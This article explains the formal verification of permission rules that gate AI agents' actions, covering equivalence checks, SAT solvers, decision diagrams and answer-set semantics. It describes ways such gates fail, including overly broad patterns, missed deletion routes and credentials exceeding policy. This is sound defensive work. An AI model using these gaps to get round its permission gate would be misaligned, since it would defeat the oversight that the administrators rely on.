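# Formal verification of rule-based safety specifications when rules are rewritten or learned

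## Safety rules, what they decide, and what can be proved about them

Formal verification of safety rules uses mathematical proof to establish what a set of rules permits and whether an edited version still permits the same things. The rules govern software that acts on someone's behalf, especially AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions, such as deleting a file or paying a refund, and carry them out through software tools. A rule might block every refund above $500. A separate program checks each action the model proposes against the rules and allows or blocks it, so enforcement does not depend on the model's own compliance.

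By 2026 such gates were ordinary products. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing company, opened one to all its customers in March of that year. The gate sits between the agent and its tools. Administrators can write rules in ordinary language, and the system converts them automatically into Cedar, a formal language (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Coding agents have gates too. Users of Claude Code write allow, ask and deny rules, which the surrounding program, not the model, enforces (Anthropic, *Configure permissions*). OpenAI's Codex sorts commands into allow, prompt and forbidden, and when several rules match, it applies the strictest decision (OpenAI, *Rules*). These gates descend from access control, the part of a computer system that determines who may read or change what. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang,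 2026) surveys the attempts to apply it to agents.

Safety rules have to be revised after they are first written. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) observes that safety requirements are rarely complete before deployment, because new attacks and new uses turn up later. Even a complete set would become outdated. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that learns rule edits from labelled examples, points out that developers update the model, add tools and revise prompts while the rules stay the same. Some rule edits are deliberate. *Agenra* (2026) cites an AI app builder whose developers doubled the agent's free-message quota in a single proposed code change. Other edits are close to accidental. When a Claude Code user approves a shell command and picks "don't ask again", the program saves a new rule, which according to Anthropic then applies to future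 sessions anywhere in that code repository. Approving one chained command can save up to five rules. Codex may also propose a rule, which OpenAI advises users to review carefully before accepting. After a few months of such edits, the rule set may no longer decide cases the way its writers intended.

### From atoms to decisions

Take an agent that runs commands on a computer under two rules:

- Rule 1 blocks an action if it is destructive and the file is not temporary.
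- Rule 2 blocks an action if it is destructive, the file is temporary and it lies in a system path (a folder that the operating system needs).

Rule 1 comes from Ma and colleagues, who apply it to commands such as `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Rule 2 covers a case that Rule 1 does not. An installer may put temporary files in a system folder, and deleting one halfway through an update could break the machine.

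The two rules refer to three atoms, that is, basic yes-or-no conditions: the action is destructive, the file is temporary, the file lies in a system path. Behind each atom stands a small program that inspects the proposed action and returns true or false. "Not" here means plain falsehood. (Some rule languages use default negation instead, where "not p" means that p cannot be derived from the rules.)

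A case is one way of settling all the atoms, so three atoms give 2³ = 8 cases. A rule set, or policy, is a finite set of rules that together decide whether each possible action is allowed or blocked. Mathematically it is a function P from cases to decisions. Nguyen and colleagues define an agent's guardrail in just this way, as a map from events to "allow" or "refuse". The allowed set A(P) contains every action that P allows, and since the rules see an action only through its atoms, one can write it as a set of cases:

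A(P) = {c : P(c) = allow}

In the example, A(P) contains the four cases in which the action is not destructive and the one in which a destructive action targets a temporary file outside the system paths. The rules block the other three cases.

The function depends on what happens when no rule matches and what happens when matching rules disagree, and a list of rules alone doesn't settle either. In the example, anything that no rule blocks is allowed. AWS's gate blocks everything by default, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. The system of Nguyen and colleagues abstains when no rule applies and can pass the action to a fallback, such as a language model acting as judge. Changing the default changes the function, so anyone proving something about a rule set has to specify the default first.

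A case may also need to include the agent's history, not just its present action. *Agenra* deals with permissions that have usage limits, where an early call can use up authority that a later call needs. A more generous permission can then break a workflow that used to run, and checking each call alone would not reveal the problem.

Both example rules are propositional, meaning that they consist only of atoms joined by "and", "or" and "not". Other rules have variables that range over objects. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a to-do application: any user may do anything to a list that the user owns. This rule covers every user and every list, including those that do not exist yet. With ten users and a hundred lists, a propositional rule could replace it using a thousand atoms of the form "user 3 owns list 41", but the next user to sign up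 would add a hundred more. The number of cases has no limit, and sufficiently expressive rules with variables raise questions that no program can settle in general.

### Three claims about a change

Let P be the old rule set and Q the new one. There are three things one might want to know.

Equivalence means that P and Q give the same decision in every case, so A(P) = A(Q). Inclusion, or narrowing, means that P already allowed everything Q allows, so A(Q) ⊆ A(P). An invariant is a statement about decisions that must stay true through every change, such as "no payment without approval". Checking an invariant does not require the old version. If any of these claims is false, a single case, called a counterexample, is enough to show it.

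Even with three atoms, one claim can hold while another fails. The table shows four edits to the example and whether two invariants, one requiring a block and one requiring a permission, hold after each edit.

| Edit | Equivalent to the original? | Allows nothing new? | Invariant: every destructive action in a system path is blocked | Invariant: destructive actions on temporary files outside system paths are allowed |
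|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten Rule 2 to "destructive and in a system path" | Yes | Yes | Holds | Holds |
| Replace both rules with "block if destructive" | No | Yes | Holds | Fails |
| Replace both rules with "block if destructive and in a system path" | No | No | Holds | Holds |
| Delete Rule 2 | No | No | Fails | Holds |

Shortening Rule 2 changes nothing, because Rule 1 already blocks the cases that the shorter rule newly covers. Blocking every destructive action narrows what the agent may do, and a cautious reviewer might approve it, but the agent can no longer clean up its own temporary files. The third edit preserves both invariants but fails inclusion, so checking only the invariants would miss the problem. The counterexample is a destructive action on a file that is neither temporary nor in a system path, such as deleting the user's photographs.

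Equivalence is the strongest of the comparisons. It implies inclusion and preserves every invariant that the old rule set satisfied. However, an equivalent rule set also fails any invariant that the old one failed. For example, "No destructive action is ever allowed" is false of both the original two rules and the shortened version.

It can be hard to tell from reading an edit whether it makes a rule stricter or more permissive. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes an example rule that lets an agent apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 units, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An edit then narrows the exception to orders that include a limited-edition product *and* exceed 200 units. The exception now applies less often, so the rule allows more, even though the added condition looks stricter. For example,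 an order for 73 limited-edition units was previously denied the discount and now gets it. AWS's analysis tool labels the change "More permissive" for discounts and "Equivalent" for refunds, which the edit did not touch.

AWS provides separate operations for checking two of these claims about access rules on its cloud services. CheckNoNewAccess checks inclusion by comparing an updated policy with the existing one. CheckAccessNotGranted checks an invariant by taking a single policy and a list of accesses that it must not grant. In an AWS example, the inclusion check returns FAIL because the new policy grants the same actions as the old one but omits a condition the old one had.

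### Solvers, proof assistants and tests

A SAT solver searches for an assignment of true and false to the atoms of a propositional formula that makes the formula true. It returns such an assignment, or "unsatisfiable" if none exists. To check whether P and Q are equivalent, one writes a formula that is true exactly when they disagree. Any assignment the solver finds is a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" means that P and Q agree everywhere. For inclusion, the formula is "Q allows and P blocks". Given the last edit in the table, the solver would return the case in which all three atoms are true, which is a destructive action on a temporary file in a system path.

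Eight cases are easy to check by hand, but Ma and colleagues work with 16 to 24 atoms per application area, and 24 atoms give 16,777,216 cases. A solver discards whole blocks of cases as soon as a few atoms' values rule them out, so it doesn't have to check every case individually. On many practical problems, this works for formulas with tens of thousands of variables.

SMT solvers do the same job for formulas that also contain numbers, strings and sets. The discount example needs one because 73 is a number, not a truth value. In his lecture slides *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2026), the Stanford computer scientist Clark Barrett translates a storage-access policy into such a formula, with one condition requiring that a string begin with "cs240/Exam". Because these formulas can express more, an SMT solver may stop without an answer on some kinds of them.

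A person or a program gives a proof assistant definitions, a statement and a proof. The assistant checks every step, then accepts the proof or reports where it fails. The statement can cover infinitely many rule sets at once, whereas a solver's answer covers only the rule sets in the query. For instance, Disselkoen and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that, in their model of Cedar, a request is denied whenever any forbidding rule matches it. This theorem holds for every rule set in the modelled language.

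Tests are an easier alternative to proof. Codex lets the author of a rule attach sample commands that should match and others that should not, and checks them when it loads the file, which catches typing errors. But suppose someone deletes Rule 2 and replays a month of logs through both versions. If no agent attempted a destructive action on a temporary file in a system path that month, every decision is the same and the test passes, even though the two rule sets are not equivalent. A longer log makes this less likely but still possible, and the cases missing from logs are often the rare ones that somebody wrote a rule for.

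Testing is still useful alongside proof. Disselkoen and colleagues prove properties of a readable model of Cedar, then run millions of random inputs through both the model and the faster program that customers use. Agreement on those inputs is evidence, but not proof, that the program matches the model. Tests on generated inputs found 21 bugs, and work on the proofs found another four.

### The written rule and the intended one

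All these proofs start from the rules as written. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the requirement that the policy capture what the user permits from the requirement that the system enforce that policy. Comparing P with Q can show that Q is as good or as bad as P, but it doesn't prove that either requirement is met.

Anthropic gives an example of a rule that misses its purpose. The pattern `curl http://github.com/ *` is meant to restrict a download command to GitHub addresses, but it does not match the same address with `https` or the same command typed with an extra space. A rule can also allow too much. A user might allow `devbox run *` so that an agent can work inside a development environment, but that pattern also matches `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes files. Proving that a rewritten pattern is equivalent to the original would not reveal either mistake, because the rewrite would match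 the same commands.

The atoms are a second place where the formal rules can lose their intended meaning. A proof about Rules 1 and 2 takes "the action is destructive" as given and doesn't check the small program that evaluates it. Ma and colleagues describe a version of Rule 1 that misses deletions made through `shutil.rmtree`, a Python function. The original and shortened rule sets would both allow such a deletion, even with a valid proof that they are equivalent. Nguyen and colleagues use a language model to fill in some of the facts that their rules depend on, so they claim guarantees only for what happens after that step.

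A solver can catch some mistakes where a rule differs from what its author intended. In an AWS example, a refund rule requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, where the author meant "or". The solver proves that no request can satisfy the rule, which is suspicious whatever the author intended. If a refund limit were mistyped as 5,000 instead of 500, the solver would catch it only if someone had separately written an invariant about large refunds, and invariants are also written text with their own atoms.

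Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues the agent a general credential for sending mail. The mail service correctly validates the credential and delivers a message to Bob. The system has violated another inclusion requirement, that the approved policy must permit every effect the running system permits. According to Zhou and Zhang, a program can check this inclusion when the policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects are written in a suitably restricted logic, provided that the descriptions omit no effect and the agent cannot bypass the gate.

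## Checking that a rewritten propositional rule set decides the same cases

An old rule set and its rewrite are easy to compare automatically as long as both consist of propositional rules. Suppose an administrator wants to merge the two example rules into one: block an action if it is destructive and the file is either not temporary or in a system path. Write d for "the action is destructive", t for "the file is temporary" and s for "the file lies in a system path", with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". The original rule set blocks an action exactly when F is true, and the merged rule blocks it exactly when G is true:

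F = (d ∧ ¬t) ∨ (d ∧ t ∧ s)

G = d ∧ (¬t ∨ s)

Joining the two rules with "or" works here because the system allows anything that neither rule blocks. If the first matching rule decided instead, the formula would have to apply each rule only to cases that no earlier rule matches. A system with three possible decisions, such as Codex, needs a formula for each decision.

### Asking a solver for a disagreement

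The two formulas go into a third one, which is true exactly when they disagree:

D = (F ∧ ¬G) ∨ (¬F ∧ G)

Most SAT solvers accept only conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all be true, where each clause joins atoms or negated atoms with "or". Multiplying a formula out into this form can make it exponentially longer. The usual way to avoid this growth is the Tseitin encoding, which *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) sets out step by step. The encoding introduces a new variable for the result of each operation in the formula. If z stands for "x or y", three clauses make z true exactly when x or y is true: (¬x ∨ z), (¬y ∨ z) and (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z). "And" has similar clauses, and a last clause requires the final result to be true. The output grows only in proportion to the original formula. The values of the atoms determine all the new variables,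 so the encoding neither adds nor removes counterexamples.

The solver then picks a value for one variable, works out which other values follow, and repeats this until it has a complete assignment or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it adds a clause that excludes the combination of values that caused it, backtracks and continues. This method is called conflict-driven clause learning.

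For F and G the solver returns "unsatisfiable", so the merged rule is equivalent to the original pair. Now suppose the administrator goes further and tries a shorter rule, H = d ∧ ¬t, which is just Rule 1. This time the solver returns d = t = s = true. With so few atoms the answers are easy to confirm by hand. All three versions allow the four cases in which the action is not destructive, which leaves four to compare:

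| Target of the destructive action | Original rules (F) | Merged rule (G) | Shorter rule (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not temporary, outside system paths | Block | Block | Block |
| Not temporary, in a system path | Block | Block | Block |
| Temporary, outside system paths | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Temporary, in a system path | Block | Block | **Allow** |

The shorter rule is wrong in one case out of eight, and it is the case for which someone wrote Rule 2.

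### Certificates for "unsatisfiable"

Anyone can check a counterexample by running both rule sets on it. An "unsatisfiable" result is harder to trust, because solvers are large, heavily optimised programs, and a bug could make a solver skip part of the search. Many solvers therefore write a certificate, which is essentially a log of the clauses they learned. A much simpler program reads the log and checks that each clause follows from the ones before it, until it reaches a contradiction.

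The example needs only a very short certificate. In one half of the question, the original rules block an action and the merged rule allows it. Because the original rules block the action, the clauses require that Rule 1 or Rule 2 matches. Because the merged rule allows it, they also require that if the action is destructive, the file is temporary and outside the system paths. The first line of the certificate is "Rule 1 does not match". To check it, the program assumes that Rule 1 matches. The action is then destructive and the file is not temporary, which contradicts the clauses. The second line is the final contradiction. Since Rule 1 does not match, Rule 2 must, so the action is destructive and the file is in a system path, which also contradicts the clauses. The other half of the question, where the merged rule blocks an action and the original rules allow it, leads to a contradiction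 without any intermediate line.

Certificates can be very long. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to settle a problem about colouring whole numbers, and the proof was about 200 terabytes. Researchers have since proved some certificate checkers correct in proof assistants, so users have to take very little software on trust.

A certificate takes the clauses as given, though, so it doesn't show that they represent the rules. If the program that translates the rules drops Rule 2, the solver will find that F and H are equivalent, and the certificate for that answer will still be valid. Replaying a counterexample on the real rule engine can expose a translation error, but an "unsatisfiable" answer provides no counterexample to replay. One can run both versions through the engine on every case if the rule set is small, but for larger ones somebody has to test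 the translator or prove it correct.

### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one atom at a time, is an alternative to a solver query. In 1986 the computer scientist Randal Bryant showed that equivalent formulas always produce the same diagram under two restrictions. Both diagrams must test the atoms in the same order along every path, and the program that builds them must merge identical parts and remove every test whose two branches lead to the same place.

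With the order d, t, s, the diagram for F first tests whether the action is destructive and allows it if not. For a destructive action, it tests whether the file is temporary and blocks the action if not. For a temporary file, it tests whether the file lies in a system path, blocking the action if it does and allowing it otherwise. The diagram for G has exactly the same three tests. The diagram for H has only two, because s drops out, so H cannot be equivalent to F. Once a program has built the diagrams, comparing them takes almost no time. The program can also count the cases in which two rule sets disagree, whereas a single solver query returns only one.

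The difficulty is the size of the diagram, which can depend heavily on the order of the atoms. For example, a rule set with 24 atoms in twelve pairs might block an action if both atoms in any pair are true. If the order keeps the members of each pair together, the diagram has 26 nodes, counting the two final decisions. If all the first members come before all the second members, it has 8,192, because the diagram has to distinguish every combination of the first members' values. Finding a good order is a hard problem, and for some formulas every order gives an enormous diagram.

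*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (2005), by Kathi Fisler, Shriram Krishnamurthi and colleagues, presented Margrave, a tool that uses diagrams of this kind to analyse access policies. Margrave merges the diagrams of an old and a new policy into one, in which each path ends in a pair of decisions such as "deny before, permit now". An administrator can then list the changes or check, for example, whether any of them gives a particular group of users new permissions. This change-impact analysis doesn't require a written invariant, and in practice there often isn't one. In the running example, comparing F with H would give a single path ending in "block before, allow now".

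### Where shorter rules come from

Some simplifications are easy to find by comparing rules in pairs. One rule subsumes another if it gives the same decision and matches every case the other matches. If someone added "block if destructive, not temporary and in a system path" to the example, Rule 1 would subsume it, and the administrator could delete the new rule. Developers of expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying hundreds of hand-written rules, were automating this kind of check in the 1980s. In 1982 Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe described a program that checked ONCOCIN, an expert system for cancer chemotherapy, for conflicting, redundant, subsumed and missing rules.

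Comparing rules in pairs can miss a redundant rule. Suppose someone adds "block if destructive and in a system path" to the original two rules. Rule 1 covers the new rule only when the file is not temporary, and Rule 2 only when it is, so neither subsumes it, but together they cover it completely. A solver can detect this redundancy by searching for a case that the new rule matches and the other two do not, and finding none. The same kind of query finds redundant conditions inside a rule, such as "the file is temporary" in Rule 2.

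Two-level minimisation simplifies the whole rule set at once by looking for the shortest list of "and" rules joined by "or". The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, from the 1950s, starts with the individual cases and repeatedly merges those that differ in a single atom. The example has three blocked cases, all destructive. The two with a non-temporary file merge into "destructive and not temporary", and the two in a system path merge into "destructive and in a system path". Neither merged rule alone covers all three cases, so the shortest list contains both. Factoring out "destructive" then gives the merged rule G.

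Francès de Mas and Bowles (2024), in *A novel framework for systematic propositional formula simplification based on existential graphs*, point out that this algorithm becomes exponentially inefficient as the number of variables grows. Larger formulas require heuristic programs such as ESPRESSO, which may miss the shortest version. Their own method applies rules that never increase the number of variables, clauses or literals (a literal is an atom or its negation), but it doesn't look for the shortest version either. One rule deletes a condition that already holds further out in the formula. For example, in d ∧ (¬t ∨ (d ∧ s)), the second d is unnecessary. In one of their examples, direct conversion to CNF gives 30 clauses containing 124 literals, while applying this rule first reduces this to 14 clauses and 44 literals.

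Some simplifications solvers use internally are unsuitable for rewriting rules, because a solver only has to preserve whether a solution exists. If a formula forces two atoms to have the same value, a solver may replace one with the other everywhere and drop the requirement that they be equal. Francès de Mas and Bowles keep that requirement in the result, because the new formula would not be equivalent to the original without it.

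An administrator does not need to trust the simplifier, whether it is ESPRESSO, a language model or a colleague, because the equivalence check depends only on the two rule sets. However, the proof applies only to the rule sets as they stand. If someone later deletes Rule 1, the original Rule 2 will allow the deletion of a permanent file in a system path, while the shortened Rule 2 will still block it.

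### Simplifying under an assumption

The shorter rule H failed in one case, where the file is both temporary and in a system path. An administrator may know that this never happens. We can then add the assumption A, ¬(t ∧ s), and ask the solver for a case where A holds but F and H disagree. The assumption removes two of the eight cases, including the counterexample, and the solver now returns "unsatisfiable". A minimiser given the same assumption would produce H. Circuit designers have long used input combinations that cannot occur, which they call "don't cares", to make circuits smaller.

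The solver has now proved only that F and H agree *if* A holds, which is a weaker result than before. If the record omits this assumption, the next reader will wrongly take the record as proof that H can replace the original rules unconditionally. The record should therefore contain the assumption, both rule sets and the solver's answer, and somebody should recheck the assumption whenever the system changes.

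In this example the assumption looks doubtful because the installer that motivated Rule 2 violates it. Assumptions that are true by arithmetic, such as "a refund above $500 is also above $100", are much safer. An assumption about where programs keep their files can become false even if no one changes a rule. If a neural network judges one of the atoms, a wrong judgement can also violate the assumption when the files satisfy it.

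The gate could test the assumption on every action and raise an alarm when the assumption fails. But if the gate also blocked the destructive actions that triggered the alarm, it would be enforcing Rule 2 again, and the simplification would have saved nothing.

Assumptions can also be too strong. If two of them contradict each other, no cases remain, and the solver will report that any two rule sets are equivalent. Assuming that no action is ever destructive would make F, G and H all equivalent for much the same reason. Before relying on a proof, it is worth using the solver to find an example that satisfies all the assumptions and matches at least one rule.

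### Solvers compared with tests and language models

Random tests and language models can also check a rule set for faults, without translating it into clauses. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) compares them with an SMT solver on CIV-Bench, a set of 832 synthetic items from clinical care. Each item pairs a set of rules, or a model of a patient's care over several visits, with a safety property it should satisfy, such as never recommending two drugs that are dangerous together. The property fails in 612 items and holds in the other 220. The researchers established the right answers without a solver by enumerating every input for the rule sets and exploring every reachable state for the models of care.

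The verifier used the solver Z3 to search for an input that violates the property. It treated "unsatisfiable" as a proof and "unknown" as an abstention, and ran each counterexample through the rules to confirm the violation. The random tester drew 1,000 inputs or sequences of events per item. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, read each item once and gave a verdict. The researchers replaced the rule names with neutral ones so that the names would not reveal the answer.

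| Method | Violations found, of 612 | False alarms, of 220 | Violations declared safe | Mean time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver | 612 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 s |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 43 | 0.004 s |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 602 | 11 | 6 | 30.2 s |

Random testing found every violation that required up to four conditions or visits to coincide, but only 56.5% of those that required six and 35.7% of those that required twelve. Most of this decline follows from the arithmetic. If a fault appears only when twelve yes-or-no conditions all have particular values, a random case triggers it with probability 1 in 4,096, and 1,000 tests will miss it about 78% of the time. Three physicians reviewed 30 of the items and, by majority vote, found 16 of 20 violations. Random testing found 18, and the solver and GPT-5.5 each found all 20.

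The researchers had predicted that the solver would find more violations than the language models, but they report that GPT-5.5 matched it. Someone who only wants to find faults in rule sets of this size could reasonably use a strong language model. But 612 correct answers do not rule out an error on the next item (the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the model's detection rate is 99.4%), and when the model answers "safe", it gives no evidence that another program can check. The solver was also about 2,000 times faster, which matters if every proposed edit triggers a check.

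CIV-Bench tests properties of single rule sets, not whether two rule sets are equivalent. This makes little difference for the solver, since only the query changes. The results for the other methods may carry over less well. A faulty rewrite may agree with the original almost everywhere, as H does, and such faults resemble the deep items on which random testing did badly. The researchers came closest to testing rewrites when they encoded three published medical guidelines, each once faithfully and once with a plausible copying error. One guideline calls for urgent treatment in pregnancy if systolic blood pressure reaches 160 or diastolic pressure reaches 110. The faulty version had "and" instead of "or", and the solver returned a patient whom the faulty rules would have left untreated because only one of the two readings was in the severe range.

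### How long the check can take

With 24 atoms, an ordinary computer can run two small rule sets on every case in seconds, without a solver. With 60 atoms, a computer that checked a billion cases per second would need more than 36 years. Solvers are usually far faster, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every input.

Deciding whether two propositional rule sets are equivalent is coNP-complete. NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has short evidence that a program can check quickly, and coNP contains those for which a "no" answer does. Equivalence is in coNP because a case that the two rule sets decide differently is short evidence for "no". It is also as hard as any problem in coNP. Given any formula, one can write a rule set that blocks exactly when the formula is true and compare it with a rule set that blocks nothing. The two are equivalent exactly when the formula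 is unsatisfiable, so a fast equivalence checker would also be a fast SAT solver. A method that ran in polynomial time on every input would prove that P equals NP, which is still an open question.

Until recently, there was reason to think that the check probably needs exponential time. The reason was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time 2^(εn), where 3-SAT is the satisfiability problem with at most three literals per clause. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations, Anthropic's under the title *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported that OpenAI also checked its result in Lean, with a slightly weaker time bound that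 still refutes the hypothesis.

*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives the new bound as 2^(O(n/√log n)) for formulas with n variables and at most O(n) clauses. The Tseitin encoding turns a disagreement formula of length L into such a formula, with the number of variables proportional to L. Checking equivalence therefore takes time 2^(O(L/√log L)), so it is no longer correct to say that the problem needs time exponential in the length of the rules. Because this bound depends on the length of the rules and not on the number of atoms, trying every case may still be faster for a very long rule set with few atoms.

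The improvement is also small, since doubling the divisor √log n requires raising n to the fourth power. Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It states that, for any fixed ε > 0, no algorithm solves every CNF formula of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). The new algorithms are consistent with this conjecture, so the worst case may still be nearly exponential.

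The refutation has changed nothing for practical solvers so far. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every assignment only if the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's method and estimates that, with one clause per variable, the improved version would overtake the best existing algorithms at about 2^420 clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

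Ryan Williams, an MIT researcher who had doubted the hypothesis for years, is more hopeful about the long run. In an AFP interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he called the refutation "still a theoretical result" but said it opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing. Progress would probably require a different kind of algorithm. Majdoddin estimates that methods built like Anthropic's cannot gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, however well their constants are tuned.

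Clause-learning solvers also have a limit that does not depend on the hypothesis. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, the form of reasoning behind clause learning, needs exponentially long proofs to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with at most one pigeon per hole. A rule set that assigns tasks to a limited number of exclusive slots can contain the same problem. A checking tool therefore needs a time limit and has to report "unknown" when it reaches that limit. For a short time during the study, the CIV-Bench verifier instead reported a solver timeout as proof that the property held, until a comparison with the independently established answers exposed the error.

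## Rules with default exceptions: when equal rule sets differ after an addition

Rule sets keep growing, but for the propositional rules considered so far, a proof that two versions are equivalent still holds after an administrator adds the same rule to both. The original two rules block an action when F is true, and the merged rule blocks it when G is true. With the same blocking rule R added, the two versions block when F ∨ R and G ∨ R are true, respectively. Both block whenever R is true, and otherwise they decide as before, where the solver has already proved that they agree. This is an instance of the replacement property of classical logic, which Pearce, Tompits and Woltran (2009) describe in *Characterising Equilibrium Logic and Nested Logic Programs*, and by which swapping part of a formula for an equivalent part gives an equivalent formula.

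To prove that two rule sets will still agree after the same rule is added to both, one has to compare their permitting rules and their forbidding rules separately, not just their final decisions. Suppose that AWS's gate has a rule that forbids refunds and none that permits them, and an administrator deletes the forbidding rule. Every decision stays the same, because the gate blocks refunds by default. But if a colleague later adds to both versions a rule that permits refunds, the original still blocks them, because forbidding rules take precedence, while the edited version allows them.

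Default negation brings the same difficulty inside the rules themselves.

### Default negation and answer sets

Many policies start with a general rule and gain exceptions over time. With default negation, "block if not approved" means "block unless 'approved' can be derived from the rules", so anyone can add an exception by writing a rule that concludes "approved", without editing the original rule. But this also means that adding a rule can remove a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic.

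Because conclusions can depend on the absence of other conclusions, it takes some care to define what such rules imply. Answer set programming, a form of logic programming built on default negation, does it by guessing a set of conclusions and then testing whether the rules support exactly that set. To test a guess X:

1. Delete every rule that contains "not p" for some atom p in X.
2. Delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules.

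The remaining rules, which contain no "not", are called the reduct. X is an answer set if it satisfies every rule in the reduct and no smaller part of X does. A rule set can have one answer set, several or none. For example, the single rule "block if not block" has none.

Now compare two rule sets with one rule each:

- P: block if not approved.
- Q: block.

The guess {block} passes the test for P. It does not contain "approved", so the rule loses its condition and becomes "block". The smallest set that satisfies this is {block}, which is the guess itself. The guess {approved} fails because the test deletes the rule, leaving nothing to support "approved". The other two guesses also fail, so {block} is the only answer set of P, as it is of Q.

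P and Q have identical answer sets until the fact "approved" is added to both. Any guess for P must then contain "approved", so the test deletes the blocking rule, and the only answer set is {approved}. Q still derives "block", so its answer set is {block, approved}.

The edit from P to Q is easy to make by accident. No rule in P concludes "approved", so a tool that simplifies the rule set may reasonably drop the condition "not approved". Eiter, Fink and Woltran (2005) point out in *Semantical Characterizations and Complexity of Equivalences in Answer Set Programming* that solvers make such simplifications, and that they are valid only for a complete program. Simplifying only part of a program can change the result when more rules are added later.

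An ordinary equivalence check that reads "not" as plain falsehood would have caught this edit, since P and Q disagree when "approved" is true. But that check is unreliable for default negation. Classically, "block if not approved" and "approved if not block" are equivalent, because both are true exactly when at least one of the two atoms is true. As rules with default negation, the first has the answer set {block} and the second has {approved}, because each rule derives its conclusion when the other atom can't be derived.

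### Four notions of equivalence

Whether P and Q count as equivalent depends on what may be added to them. Eiter and colleagues study four notions of equivalence that differ only in which additions are allowed. The table matches each notion to what a learning system may write.

| Notion | Additions after which the answer sets must still agree | Suitable when a learner may write |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equivalence | None | Nothing, because the rule set is frozen |
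| Uniform equivalence | Any facts | Facts about each new case |
| Relativised equivalence | Facts, or rules, that use only atoms from a fixed list | Only about the listed atoms |
| Strong equivalence | Any rules | Any rule |

Strong equivalence implies uniform equivalence, which implies ordinary equivalence. Relativised equivalence limits additions to those built from a given list of atoms. Its uniform version allows only facts to be added, while its strong version allows rules. Both versions reduce to ordinary equivalence when the list is empty, and to full uniform and full strong equivalence, respectively, when it contains every atom in the two rule sets.

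Ordinary equivalence covers only the case where no facts are added to the rules. A gate built on answer sets would typically add facts describing each proposed action, such as "destructive" and "temporary", and block the action if "block" follows. Showing that two rule sets give the same decision in every case therefore requires uniform equivalence, at least for the atoms that describe actions.

P and Q are ordinarily equivalent but not uniformly equivalent. However, they are strongly equivalent relative to any list that omits "approved", because no permitted addition can derive it. So simplifying P to Q is safe if the system prevents the learner from writing rules that mention "approved". The proof then assumes this restriction, so somebody has to enforce it.

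A fixed list is also useful when a rewrite introduces new atoms. Lierler (2019), in *Strong Equivalence and Program's Structure in Arguing Essential Equivalence between Logic Programs*, describes how programmers often write a plain version first and then rewrite it for speed, sometimes with automatic tools. A common step is to name a condition. For example, P might become "unapproved if not approved" and "block if unapproved". The new version's answer set is {unapproved, block}, so it is not even ordinarily equivalent to P, although nothing of substance has changed. Lierler proves that rewrites of this kind produce a conservative extension, meaning that the old and new answer sets match one to one when the new atoms are ignored.

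The original and rewritten rules can stop agreeing if someone later adds both "approved" and "unapproved" as facts, because together these block the action only in the rewritten version. Osorio, Navarro and Arrazola, in *Applications of Intuitionistic Logic in Answer Set Programming*, therefore separate user atoms, which anyone may use in new rules, from reserved atoms, which only the rewriting tool may use. They look for rewrites that remain conservative extensions whatever rules are added using only user atoms.

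### Additions that only rules can make

Two rule sets can agree after every added fact and still differ after an added rule. The standard example uses a rule with "or" in its conclusion. Suppose a policy requires a record of some kind for every large payment, and someone has written the requirement in two ways:

- Version 1: notify or log.
- Version 2: notify if not log; log if not notify.

Both versions have the answer sets {notify} and {log}. In both, adding the fact "notify" leaves only {notify}, adding "log" leaves only {log}, and adding both gives {notify, log}. The two versions are uniformly equivalent.

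A learner adds two rules, "log if notify" and "notify if log", so that neither record exists without the other. Version 1 then has the single answer set {notify, log}, while Version 2 has none. If the guess is {notify, log}, the test deletes both original rules of Version 2. Each of the two added rules then depends on the other's conclusion, so neither atom can be derived. The empty set also satisfies these rules, so the guess fails. A guess with only one atom fails because the added rules derive the other, and the empty guess fails because the original rules derive both.

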